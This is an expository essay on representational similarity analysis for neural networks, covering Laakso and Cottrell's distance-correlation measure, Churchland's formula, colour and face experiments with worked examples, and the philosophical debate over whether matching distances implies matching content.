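# Comparing neural networks by the distances between their internal states

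## Why networks cannot be compared unit by unit

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple processing units with weighted connections between them. Researchers in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning often want to know how similar two networks are internally, or how similar a network is to a brain. One family of methods uses distances between internal states. The researcher gives both systems the same inputs, records the internal activity each input produces, and checks whether inputs that produce nearby patterns of activity in one system also do so in the other. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) proposed this for artificial networks in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, and neuroscientists use a closely related method to compare brain recordings with computer models.

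A unit in one network generally has no counterpart in the other, so we cannot compare the networks by matching their units. We compare the distances between their internal states instead.

### Layers, seeds and state space

The units of a typical network are arranged in layers. The input units hold numbers that encode an image, a word or a spectrum of light. Each unit in the next layer multiplies those numbers by its own connection weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. ReLU, a common activation function, changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive sums as they are. A unit with inputs x₁, x₂, …, weights w₁, w₂, … and bias b has the value σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where σ is the activation function. The following layer uses these values as its inputs, and so on until the output layer gives the answer. The layers between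 input and output are called hidden layers, and their units are called hidden units or, in much of the literature, "neurons".

Training starts from random weights. An algorithm then compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over many examples, each time shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The random start is necessary. In an example from the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, all the weights in a layer start at the same value, so every unit computes the same thing and receives the same correction, and ordinary training never makes the units differ. A single number, the seed, fixes the random draws. In *PolyPythias* (2025), a set of 45 language-model training runs made to study the effect of the seed, it determines both the starting weights and the order of the training data. Training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outlying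 runs, but the individual weights differ because each run starts from different ones.

When a trained network receives an input, each hidden unit takes some value. The list of these values for one layer is the activation vector for that input. This vector is a point in the layer's state space, which has one axis per unit. In their first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell trained networks with three hidden units to sort 627 colour samples into five colours, so each sample became a point in a three-dimensional space. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, plotted the points for a network of the same kind, and samples of the same colour fell in the same region. Layers with more than three units work the same way, but their state spaces cannot be drawn directly. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, similarly describe a brain region as a space with one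 axis per neuron, in which each pattern of activity is a point.

### The correspondence problem

Output layers are easy to compare unit by unit. If two networks sort samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, the "red" unit in one corresponds to the "red" unit in the other because a designer assigned both to that color. Hidden units have no labels to match them by, because training determines what each one represents.

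The two networks may also differ in size. A layer with three hidden units has a three-dimensional state space and a layer with ten has a ten-dimensional one, so their axes cannot be paired one to one. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore turned this problem into a general objection in 1992. They argued that two state spaces can be the same only if their dimensions are the same, which requires a criterion for when two dimensions are the same. Laakso and Cottrell restated the objection for networks with different numbers of units and different weights, asking how anyone could tell that such networks represent their inputs in the same way.

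Having the same number of units does not make two networks much easier to compare unit by unit, because the order of units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. If two units in a layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, every sum in the next layer contains the same terms in a different order. The network still computes the same function, but its list of weights changes, and so does every activation vector in which the two units differ. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this and other weight changes that preserve a network's function. A layer of n units has n! equivalent orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the numbers for separate hidden layers multiply, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) sets out. Three units have 6 orderings, while two layers of ten units have about 13 trillion.

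Units are not always interchangeable. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), this symmetry breaks in sparse networks, where many connections are missing, and in networks with certain linear shortcut connections around a layer. That could give the units of two networks of identical design a natural order, but it doesn't help with networks of different designs.

If arbitrary order were the only problem, a computer could solve it by searching for the best ordering. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tried this in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture from different random starts, reaching accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They then recorded every unit's activity over a large set of images and paired each unit with the unit in another network whose activity correlated best with its own. Correlation measures how closely two lists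 of numbers follow each other, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 1 when multiplying one list by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other, and 0 when the two have no straight-line relation.

Some units had nearly perfect partners, with correlations close to 1, but the worst-matched units had partners correlated at only about 0.3. Li and colleagues suggest that this may happen because networks use different numbers of units to cover the same thing. For example, one network might use six units for the variety of human faces where another uses five. A strict one-to-one pairing then leaves the sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner, even though both networks handle faces well. This fits their wider finding that groups of units in different networks covered common subspaces, but the individual units divided those subspaces along different axes.

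The figures are lower for language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) took five copies of GPT-2, an early language model, that differed only in their seeds, and correlated every unit of one copy with every unit of the others over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). To allow for chance, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the units of the other copy. They counted a unit as universal if its best correlations beat that baseline by more than 0.5 on average. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 units (1.3%) passed, and in the small model 4.16% did. The conditions were deliberately favourable, since the copies shared the same architecture and data, so one would expect even fewer matches between networks that differ in more than the seed.

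The exact percentages deserve little weight because they depend heavily on the threshold for calling a unit universal, and Gurnee and colleagues concede that no principled threshold exists. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) count 5.7% of the small model's units as universal late in training at a threshold of 0.5, but 11.3% at 0.4 and 2.4% at 0.6. A count of single units also misses any feature that one network keeps in one unit and another spreads over four. The low figures are therefore good evidence that separately trained networks end up with different axes, but poor evidence that they hold different information.

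The problem is worse for brains, because the recording equipment adds its own mismatch. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), the paper that set out the neuroscientists' version of the distance method, starts from the difficulty of relating a model's units to the channels of a brain recording. A channel may be a single cell or a voxel, one of the small blocks into which a scanner divides its image of the brain. Matching voxels is hard even between two people, and Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that it generally takes a separate set of experimental data.

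### Distances need no matching of axes

Laakso and Cottrell's way out was to stop asking what the axes are. The distance between two points in one state space is a single number, however many axes the space has. For activation vectors a and b it is the ordinary Euclidean distance,

d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …),

with one squared difference for each unit. Reordering the units reorders the terms under the root and leaves the sum alone, so all 13 trillion orderings in the earlier example give the same distances. A network with ten units just has more terms to add up than a network with three.

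The method does require labelled points, meaning that the researcher must know which stimulus produced each activation vector in both systems. The researcher needs these labels to compare the distance between stimuli A and B in one system with the distance between them in the other. Labelling the points is much easier than matching units, because the experimenter chose the stimuli and can use them to pair the vectors without matching anything inside the networks.

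Reordering the units is one example of an isometry, a mapping between spaces that leaves every distance unchanged. Shifting all the points by the same amount, rotating them together and reflecting them are also isometries. An isometry can also map points into a space with more axes. For example, a drawing on a flat sheet keeps all its distances when someone pins the sheet to the wall of a room. Every isometry preserves the arrangement of the points relative to one another, which is called the representational geometry. Enlarging the arrangement is not an isometry because it multiplies every distance by the same factor, though it keeps the proportions.

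For m stimuli there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs and as many distances. Researchers usually set them out in a square table with the stimuli along the top and again, in the same order, down the side. This is the dissimilarity matrix. Each cell holds the distance between the stimulus of its row and the stimulus of its column, the diagonal holds zeros because every stimulus lies at distance zero from itself, and the half above the diagonal mirrors the half below. The size of the table depends on the number of stimuli alone. Ten stimuli give a ten-by-ten table for a layer of three units, for a layer of 4,096 units and for a patch of cortex, and the tables line up cell by cell. (Other measures of difference can fill the cells. Neuroscientists often use one minus the correlation between two activity patterns.)

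The table of distances is designed to leave out which unit did what, but that information sometimes matters. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of word representations built so that each axis has a meaning, such as a scale from dark to bright. Rotating such a space destroys the meaning of its axes but leaves every distance unchanged. The few universal units in GPT-2 suggest that axes are not completely arbitrary in ordinary networks either.

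### Four stimuli in three networks

A small invented example makes the difference concrete. Four stimuli, A, B, C and D, go into three networks, X, Y and Z. The hidden layers of X and Z have two units each and that of Y has three. The activation vectors are:

| Stimulus | Network X | Network Y | Network Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| B | (3, 0) | (1, 7, 1) | (3, 0) |
| C | (0, 4) | (1, 1, 9) | (0, 1) |
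| D | (3, 4) | (1, 7, 9) | (3, 1) |

In X the four points are the corners of a rectangle, three wide and four high. The distance from A to D is its diagonal, √(3² + 4²) = 5. All of X's distances together make this dissimilarity matrix:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Four stimuli make six pairs, so each network comes down to six numbers:

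| Pair | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| A–C | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| A–D | 5 | 10 | √10 ≈ 3.16 |
| B–C | 5 | 10 | √10 ≈ 3.16 |
| B–D | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| C–D | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The coordinates of X and Y have little in common. Y has an extra unit, its first unit gives 1 for every stimulus, and no entry for any stimulus matches the entry in the same position in X. But every distance in Y is twice the corresponding distance in X, because the points in Y form the same rectangle at double size, shifted and placed on a plane in three-dimensional space.

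Z's units, by contrast, correlate perfectly with X's. The first unit behaves exactly like X's first unit, and the second gives a quarter of the output of X's second unit. A search for matching units by correlation, like the one Li and colleagues ran, would therefore pair them perfectly. But the rectangle is now low and wide, so the stimulus nearest to A is C, whereas in X it is B. It isn't obvious that this should count as a difference, because a later layer that takes input from Z could multiply its weight on the second unit by four and produce the same answers as a layer that takes input from X.

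One question is how to turn two columns of distances into a single score, and whether that score should rate Z as similar to X or very different from it. Alex Williams of the Flatiron Institute, writing in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, cites a review that found well over 30 measures of similarity in use, not all of them built on distances. He adds that such scores matter only insofar as they point to the mechanisms of computation. His point raises a second question, which no choice of formula settles. If two networks score high, does it follow that their internal states have the same content, or that the networks reach their answers by the same strategy, using the same features in the same steps?

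## Correlating distances in two networks, and the first experiments

Laakso and Cottrell reduce the two columns of distances to a single score by correlating them. The score is high when pairs of stimuli that lie far apart in one network also tend to lie far apart in the other. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give both networks the same m stimuli and record the hidden layer's activation vector for each one.
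2. For each network, list the Euclidean distances between all m(m − 1)/2 pairs of activation vectors.
3. Put the two lists in the same order, so that the distance between stimuli A and B has the same place in both.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two lists.

Laakso and Cottrell write only "correlation" for the last step. Townsend, who later repeated their experiments, takes this to be Pearson's r, the usual kind. For two lists x and y with averages x̄ and ȳ,

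r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²).

Each term in the numerator multiplies a stimulus pair's deviation from the average distance in the first network by its deviation in the second. The product is positive if the pair is further apart than average in both networks or closer than average in both, and negative if it is further apart than average in one and closer in the other. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1.

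In the four-stimulus example, the distances in network X average 4. Their deviations from that average, in the order A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D, C–D, are −1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and −1. The deviations in Y are twice as large, so r = 8/√(4 × 16) = 1.

In Z the average distance is about 2.39, and the deviations from it are about 0.61, −1.39, 0.77, 0.77, −1.39 and 0.61. The diagonals of the rectangle, A–D and B–C, are longer than average in both X and Z, which raises r. But A–B and C–D are shorter than average in X and longer than average in Z, which lowers r almost as much. The other two pairs add nothing to the numerator because they are exactly average in X. This gives r = 0.32/√(4 × 5.80) ≈ 0.07. By this measure, Y matches X perfectly and Z is almost unrelated to X, even though Z's units correlate perfectly with X's.

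### The alternative of comparing trees by eye

Researchers could already examine the distances in a hidden layer with cluster analysis. It joins the two nearest activation vectors into a group, then the next nearest vectors or groups, until everything belongs to one group. The result can be drawn as a tree whose lowest forks connect the stimuli with the closest activation vectors. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg used this method in 1987 on NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. In their tree, the hard "c" sound was next to "k", and the highest fork separated vowels from consonants.

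One could make a tree for each of two networks and look for similarities. Laakso and Cottrell print two such trees for their own networks, with 31 of the 627 colour samples on each. They objected that comparing trees by eye does not yield a number, and they knew of no accepted way to measure how similar two trees are. Comparing by eye can also mislead, because the branches at any fork can swap places on the page without changing the tree. A tree also leaves out much of the geometry, since it shows how far apart two groups were when they merged but not how far each member of one lies from each member of the other.

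### What the score ignores

The score depends only on distances, so shifts, rotations and reflections don't change it. Because the score is a correlation, changing the overall scale doesn't affect it either, which is why Y scored 1 with every distance doubled. Laakso and Cottrell name these four invariances, meaning changes that leave a measure's score the same.

Correlation also ignores a change that they do not mention, since adding the same amount to every distance alters the shape but leaves r unchanged. Suppose a network W has three hidden units and places the four stimuli at alternate corners of a box with sides of about 8.4, 9.9 and 11.2. Its six distances are 13, 14, 15, 15, 14 and 13, each 10 more than in X, so the correlation between W and X is exactly 1. But the points in W are almost equally far apart, with the longest distance only 15% longer than the shortest, compared with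 two-thirds longer in X. The points in W also do not lie on a flat surface, as those in X do.

A score of 1 means that the two lists of distances have an increasing linear relationship, so the nearest pair in one network is also the nearest pair in the other. However, one arrangement isn't necessarily a scaled copy of the other.

### Churchland's formula

The work began as a defence of the philosopher Paul Churchland, who held that a network's state space captures similarity of meaning. Churchland in turn used the colour results in 1998 to answer his critics, an answer that Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, reject. In the same article he gave a formula of his own, which Townsend sets out and tests. It uses the average activation vector of each category, which Churchland called the prototype. Lines between the prototypes form the edges of a solid figure, and the formula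 compares the two networks' figures edge by edge:

similarity = 1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′).

Here AB is the length of an edge in the first network, A′B′ is the length of the corresponding edge in the second, and the average is over all edges. The score lies between 0 and 1.

If A, B, C and D in the earlier example are prototypes, every edge in Y is twice as long as in X, so each fraction is 1/3 and the score is 0.67. In Z, two of the six edges are unchanged and contribute 0, two shrink from 4 to 1 and contribute 0.6 each, and the two diagonals shrink from 5 to 3.16 and contribute about 0.23 each. The average is 0.275, so the score is 0.725. The formula therefore gives Z, the distorted rectangle, a higher score than Y, which is an exact copy of X at twice the size.

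Churchland saw that scale was a problem and suggested a correction. Before comparing the edges, one multiplies all the lengths in the second network by a factor c, which is the total edge length in the first network divided by the total in the second. The correction puts Y and Z in the right order:

| Measure | X and Y | X and Z | X and W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of distances | 1 | 0.07 | 1 |
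| Churchland's formula | 0.67 | 0.725 | 0.44 |
| Churchland's formula with the factor c | 1 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The corrected formula distinguishes W from a copy of X, which correlation does not, but it gives high scores too easily. The gap between two lengths is a large fraction of their sum only when the lengths are very different, so even arrangements with nothing in common score well above zero. Townsend gives an example with four points in two arrangements. Point A is closest to D and furthest from B in the first, and closest to B and furthest from D in the second. The correlation is −0.48, but Churchland's formula gives 0.69, which looks like moderate agreement. Townsend prefers the correlation for this reason.

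### Sorting colours

Laakso and Cottrell tried out their measure on their colour-sorting networks. A spectrophotometer had recorded the light from each of the 627 samples at 61 wavelengths between 400 and 700 nanometres. The first experiment asked whether networks that receive the same light in different forms, like animals of different species with different eyes, would arrive at the same internal arrangement. There were four forms of input:

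- The "real" encoding used 12 of the readings, each as a number between 0 and 1.
- The "binary" encoding wrote each of the 12 readings as an eight-digit binary number, which makes 96 inputs of 0 or 1.
- The "gaussian" encoding turned each reading into a bump of activity spread over five units.
- The "sequential" encoding gave only the sample's position in the database, from 001 to 627, with one input unit for each digit.

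The sequential encoding contains no measurements of light. A network can still learn from it because the database lists the samples by colour, starting with 115 reds and 120 yellows, so a sample's position largely indicates its colour. But the distances between inputs are strange. Sample 245 becomes (0.2, 0.4, 0.5), which is exactly as far from sample 345 as from sample 244.

For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden units, each starting from different random weights. They used 523 samples for training and the other 104 to decide when to stop. Then they ran all the samples through each trained network, which gave 196,251 distances per network, and correlated each network's distances with those of every other network.

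Networks with the same encoding all correlated above 0.87. Networks with different encodings also correlated, at above 0.8 among the binary, real and gaussian groups and somewhat lower between these groups and the sequential networks.

The significance of this agreement between hidden layers depends on how similar the inputs already were, so Laakso and Cottrell applied the same measure to the inputs. They had expected the encodings to differ, but the real and gaussian inputs correlated at nearly 1, so the agreement between those two groups of networks is no surprise. The binary inputs are a better test because they correlated with the other two at only about 0.6, and the hidden layers correlated more strongly than that. The sequential inputs had almost no correlation with the others, so nearly all of the agreement in those networks' hidden layers must have come from learning the same five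 categories.

The second experiment varied the size of the hidden layer from 1 to 10 units. It used the real encoding, now with all 61 readings, and a variation on the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among those with three to ten, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for both encodings. For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell also trained ten more networks with five hidden units, and these correlated at 0.929 and 0.944 on average. Adding units therefore made little difference to how the internal states were arranged.

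The hidden layers correlated far more strongly with one another than with their input, which suggests that they did not agree only because each had copied its input. The average correlation between hidden layer and input was 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential one.

The exception in the second experiment was the correlation between networks with the real encoding and networks with the sequential encoding, which was only about 0.3, lower than in the first experiment. Laakso and Cottrell think the most likely reason is that these networks had less training. In the first experiment, training could run for 10,000 cycles and stopped early only if the network had gone as long without improvement as it had taken to reach its best result. In the second, training could stop at any point after 500 cycles if the last 50 had brought no improvement.

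That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training the same networks for longer. This matters because they conclude that their measure can find similar representations however the inputs are encoded, and only the first experiment supports this for very different encodings. In the second experiment, the encoding mattered far more than the number of hidden units. Networks with the same encoding agreed at about 0.93, and networks with different encodings at about 0.3.

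Laakso and Cottrell published a longer account of the work in 2000. Townsend recreated its full set of experiments and got similar results. He attributes the small differences to random starting points and to training settings that the original doesn't specify. The correlations are therefore not in much doubt, but it is less clear what they mean, and Townsend's own experiments with faces show why.

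### Recognising faces

Townsend trained networks to recognise people in photographs from two collections. CAFE has eight photographs of each of ten people, with different expressions. The Yale collection has eleven photographs of each of fifteen people, with changes of expression, lighting and glasses. Every network had one output unit per person. For each collection, Townsend trained 20 networks with 80 hidden units and 105 with between 5 and 25 hidden units (five random starts for each of the 21 sizes). They all learned the task well, with average accuracies of about 99% on the training photographs and between 91% and 99% on photographs held back for testing.

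He then calculated three correlations for each pair of networks. The first was the original measure, which used the distances between all the photographs. The second used only the distances between category averages, with one average activation vector for each person. The third used only the distances between photographs of the same person. Churchland had argued that the last two kinds of distance carry meaning. In his view, the distances between averages reflect how similar the categories are, and a point's distance from its category's average reflects how typical an example it is.

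| Distances compared | CAFE, 80 units | Yale, 80 units | CAFE, 5–25 units | Yale, 5–25 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between all photographs | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Between category averages | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Between photographs of the same person | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

(Townsend gives the lowest CAFE figure in the bottom row as 0.08 in one place and 0.06 in another.)

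For the smaller networks, the averages hardly correlate, even though the original measure gives scores of 0.83 and 0.74, which suggest strong agreement. Knowing that one small network places two people close together barely helps predict whether another does. The networks also differ in which photographs of one person they place closest together.

### How clusters raise the score

The scores are high because every accurate network has to put photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people farther apart. This contrast between short and long distances is enough to produce a high correlation, however the networks arrange the people.

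A simplified case shows how large the effect is. The 80 photographs in CAFE make 3,160 pairs. In 280 of them both photographs show the same person, and in the other 2,880 they show different people. Suppose that all photographs of one person land on a single point, so that the distances within each cluster are zero. Suppose also that the distances between clusters have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of s in both networks, and that the two networks arrange their clusters in completely unrelated ways. If p is the fraction of pairs that lie within a cluster, then:

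- the average distance in each network is 1 − p
- the variance of the distances in each network is (1 − p)(p + s²)
- the covariance between the two lists, which is the average product of their deviations, is (1 − p)p

Pearson's r is the covariance divided by the variance when both lists have the same variance, so

r = p / (p + s²).

For CAFE, p is 280/3,160, or about 0.089, so r is about 0.69 if s is 0.2 and about 0.90 if s is 0.1. These are scores for two networks whose distances are related only through which photographs show the same person.

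The formula also fits Townsend's figures for the small networks fairly well. The Yale photographs fall into more and larger groups, and p is only about 0.061, so the formula predicts a lower score for Yale than for CAFE. With s at 0.14, it gives 0.82 for CAFE and 0.76 for Yale, while Townsend measured 0.83 and 0.74. Real clusters have some width, so the formula doesn't fully describe the data, but it can explain scores of that size without assuming any shared arrangement of the people.

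If the distances between clusters in one network have a correlation of ρ with those in the other, the formula becomes r = (p + ρs²)/(p + s²). For CAFE with s at 0.2, raising ρ from 0 to 1 raises the score only from 0.69 to 1. A score of 0.75 is therefore close to what ρ = 0 would give, and a reader who assumes that unrelated networks score 0 will badly overrate it.

Churchland's formula does not solve this problem, even though it was designed for category averages. Townsend found that it gave 0.94 for CAFE and 0.93 for Yale on the averages of the small face networks, where the correlation was 0.07. The averages are all roughly the same distance apart, so any edge in one network has nearly the same length as any edge in another. With s at 0.14, unrelated arrangements should score about 0.92.

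### What the larger networks share

In the networks with 80 hidden units, the category averages correlate at 0.81 and 0.82, so these networks do tend to represent the same people as similar, although nobody trained them to. Townsend suggests that the smaller networks may have lacked the capacity to encode relations between people that the task did not require, and says the difference needs more research.

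The comparison is not entirely fair to the small networks, because the 20 larger ones were all the same size, while the 105 smaller ones came in 21 sizes and were mostly compared with networks of a different size. Width may also explain the result, since a wide layer with random weights tends to preserve the distances between its inputs better than a narrow one does. Two wide networks given the same photographs may therefore have similar arrangements before training, and training may preserve much of that similarity.

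Agreement among networks also does not imply agreement with people. In one of the 80-unit networks, Townsend identified the two people whose averages were closest and the two whose averages were furthest apart, but he could not say whether a human observer would find the first two faces more alike than the second two. Churchland's favourite example was a face network that placed male and female faces in separate regions, but that network had output units for gender, so its training required the division. Townsend's networks had no such units and did not necessarily arrange faces by gender.

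Garzón objected in 2003 that Laakso and Cottrell's method requires both networks to receive identical inputs, whereas people learn the same concepts from different examples. Category averages avoid this requirement, because two networks that have seen different photographs of the same ten people still have ten averages each to compare. However, averaging leaves far fewer distances to work with. Ten people give 45, and five colours give only ten.

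### The colour results again

Clusters should inflate the score more for colours than for faces, because there are fewer categories. With five colours of roughly equal size, about a fifth of all pairs lie within one colour. If the clusters are tight and s is 0.2, two networks with unrelated arrangements would score about 0.83. That value of s is realistic for a layer of three units. If each unit is either off or fully on, the possible states are the corners of a cube, and the distances between corners have a standard deviation of about 0.21 times their average.

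So the correlations above 0.8 that Laakso and Cottrell found between encodings could arise mostly because all the networks sorted the samples into the same five groups. The higher figures, such as 0.934, are harder to explain this way, but not impossible, since s = 0.1 would give 0.95.

The same calculation helps explain the low score of 0.3. If both groups of networks had gathered each colour into a tight cluster, the score should have been much higher, even if the two groups arranged their clusters in unrelated ways, unless the distances between clusters varied enormously. At least one group probably still had loose clusters, which would fit Laakso and Cottrell's suggestion that the networks needed more training.

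Townsend trained new colour networks and compared their category averages directly, which gave better evidence that such networks share more than their categories. The averages were arranged very similarly from network to network. They also matched the Munsell system, a standard arrangement of colours by hue, lightness and saturation. Distances between the averages correlated with distances in Munsell space at 0.85 to 0.95 for networks that classified hue or lightness, and at 0.67 to 0.79 for networks that classified saturation.

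Townsend leaves open why the colour networks arrange their categories similarly while the small face networks do not. One reason may be that colours shade into each other. A sample on the border between yellow and green has to lie near both groups, so the groups end up close together in every network that learns the task. Photographs of ten different people include few borderline cases, so a small network can put the people almost anywhere, as long as it keeps them apart.

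## Whether equal distances mean equal content

Townsend's colour networks arrange their categories in nearly the same way. Laakso and Cottrell would conclude that the networks' internal states have similar content, but Fodor and Lepore would deny that this follows. The content of a state is what it represents. The content of a belief that it is raining, for example, determines what the weather must be like for the belief to be true.

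### State-space semantics and the 1992 challenge

According to Churchland's theory, state-space semantics, similarity of meaning is closeness in a state space. Laakso and Cottrell argue that the theory deserves to be taken seriously because it would explain why people largely agree about which things are alike, why they recognise a word faster just after a related one, and why some members of a category seem more typical than others.

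In Churchland's early examples, as Townsend describes them, a point's content depended on its absolute position. Each axis of the space stood for a property, and a point's coordinates gave how much of each property the represented thing had. A space for faces might have one axis for nose width and others for other features, so two faces that looked alike would have nearby points.

This works within one system, but Fodor and Lepore argued in 1992 that it fails between two. Their argument, which Laakso and Cottrell quote, has four steps:

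1. Two concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the same state space.
2. To compare the concepts of two people, we therefore have to know when their state spaces are the same.
3. Two state spaces are the same only if their dimensions are the same. Since this is a theory of meaning, the dimensions must have the same meaning.
4. So we have to know when two dimensions have the same meaning, which is the problem that a theory of similarity was supposed to avoid.

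Sameness of meaning is a hard problem because people hold different beliefs about the same things. Some of those beliefs may be part of what a word means, while others are just further information. Philosophers call this the analytic/synthetic distinction, and Fodor and Lepore doubt that it exists. Without it, any difference in belief might make a difference in meaning. Fodor and Lepore imagine one person who believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and another who has never heard of Guadalajara. Only the first person's semantic space has an axis for closeness to Guadalajara, and nothing in the theory determines how similar the two people's concepts of Nebraska are.

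Fodor and Lepore also ask where the axes of a state space get their meaning. If a concept gets its content from its position on the axes, the axes cannot get theirs in the same way without a regress. Churchland answered that causes in the world give the axes their meaning, so an axis stands for redness because of its causal relation to red things. Fodor and Lepore reply that the concept of a dog could then get its content directly from dogs, and its position in the space would be unnecessary.

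### Matching distances instead of axes

Laakso and Cottrell accept that a state's content depends on its relations to other states, but they reject the third step. On their view, points in two spaces represent the same thing "just in case they conform to the same set of distance relations". This comparison doesn't require interpreting the axes, and the spaces can have different numbers of them. They call their correlation a robust criterion of content similarity, exactly the kind their opponents had demanded.

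Churchland took up this idea in 1998 and replaced absolute position with relative position in his account of content. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, quotes his new formula, in which a point gets its content from its position relative to all the other contentful points and from its "causal relations to stable and objective macrofeatures of the external environment". Laakso and Cottrell's criterion does not include these causal relations, so the two views can disagree about networks whose distances match but whose inputs have nothing in common.

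The change was incomplete. Shea points out that Churchland said in the same article that he stood by his earlier replies, and that he still described neurons as the dimensions of a representational model in 2002.

### Whether similarity can replace identity

Fodor and Lepore answered in 1999 with two separate arguments. In the first, they assume for the sake of argument that someone has a good measure of similarity in meaning. They then name four jobs for a theory of meaning and argue that similarity can do none of them.

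The first job is to give the conditions under which a sentence is true. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. If Nixon were in a coma on his deathbed, his state would be similar to being dead, but the sentence would not be true. Similarity isn't enough for rough truth either. A dog resembles a cat in many ways, but anyone who calls a dog a cat is simply wrong.

Compositionality is the way the meanings of words determine the meanings of phrases and sentences. "Brown" has to contribute the same thing to "brown dog" and "brown cat". Similarity does not carry over from part to whole in this way. In Fodor and Lepore's example, "cat" has something in common with a sentence about a leopard on a mat, since both involve felines. The leopard sentence has something in common with one about a damaging explosion, since leopards and explosions are both dangerous. But the explosion sentence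 has nothing in common with "cat".

Translation needs compositionality too, although it looks more promising for similarity because translations are often only approximate. A language has infinitely many sentences but a translator's rules are finite, so the rules must pair up the words and then build the sentences from them.

The last job is to explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires. If someone wants a diamond and believes that only a trip to the jeweller will get her one, we expect her to go to the jeweller. The explanation works only if the belief and the desire are both about diamonds. Imitation diamonds are made to be similar to diamonds, but she may not want one. Two similar things are similar in some respect, and it can matter a great deal which respect that is. For example, a landscape with a tiger in it may look much like one without a tiger but be far more dangerous.

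Fodor and Lepore expected Churchland to be unmoved because they thought he wanted to give up the traditional list of problems along with the traditional solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes most defenders of similarity as rejecting many of the assumptions behind the standard theories and hoping to build an alternative. That leaves them without a theory of truth conditions for now, which is a serious gap if distances are supposed to explain what human thoughts mean. The gap is less serious when comparing two colour classifiers, which don't put sentences together or act on desires.

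Shea agrees with Fodor and Lepore that states can have similar contents only if contents can also be identical. But he thinks Laakso and Cottrell's test allows for identity, as the limiting case in which the correlation is 1. A correlation of 1 is not enough, however, because network W in the earlier example had a correlation of 1 with network X but a different shape. Identity would require equal distances, or at least proportional ones.

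### Neural spaces and semantic spaces

Fodor and Lepore's second argument in 1999 is that the measure compares the wrong spaces. Churchland had praised it for applying to networks that differ in their connections, sensory inputs and "neural dimensionality", but Fodor and Lepore had asked about semantic dimensions. The axes of a neural space are neurons, while each axis of a semantic space is a property, and a concept's position along it is the degree to which the concept's owner takes the thing it represents to have that property. A match between two neural spaces would be a match in content only if a further argument connected the two kinds of space, and Fodor and Lepore find no such argument in Churchland.

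Physicalism, the view that mental states are physical states, does not establish that equal distances mean equal content. One version holds that if two individual brain states are identical, so are the corresponding mental states. A stronger version holds that brain states of the same kind have the same kind of content. Neither version covers states in brains of different sizes that only correspond to each other under a mapping.

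Fodor and Lepore argue that such a mapping fails to preserve content. They take Churchland to mean that if one person's space fits inside another's, the first person's concepts are among the second's. Suppose my only semantic axes are hard–soft, black–white and heavy–light, and my concept of a rock is a region in that space. Your space has the same three axes, and you put rocks in the same place on them. But you also have an axis for animacy, and you think rocks are more animate than turtles. Our concepts agree on every axis we share, but they hardly seem to be the same concept.

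This is a good objection to comparing only the shared axes, but a weaker one to correlating distances, because the distances in your space include the differences in animacy. Suppose the two axes of the rectangle in the earlier example are all the axes in my semantic space, and D is my concept of a rock. You place A, B, C and D at the same corners, but you have a third axis, animacy, on which D scores 6 and the others score 0. The distances from D to A, B and C grow from 5, 4 and 3 to about 7.8, 7.2 and 6.7, and the other three stay the same. The correlation between our distances drops from 1 to about 0.36. So the measure does reflect your strange beliefs about rocks, but it provides no principled way to decide how low the correlation must fall before we have different concepts.

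At the end of their paper, Fodor and Lepore argue that the approach fails even for brain states. They hold that a brain state's function at least partly determines what kind of state it is. In a small brain, a certain pattern of activity might have the function of causing the animal to flee. If the same neurons were placed in a larger brain, with all the connections among them kept, the pattern could still occur. But its effects would depend on which other neurons it now reached, so it might no longer cause flight, and it might have no function at all.

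An engineer could likewise copy a layer of an artificial network into a larger network and leave its outputs unconnected. Every distance would stay the same, but the copy would have no effect on the rest of the network. Someone could avoid the objection by denying that a pattern's function matters to what kind of state it is, but then it becomes harder to explain why a match between patterns should tell us anything about content.

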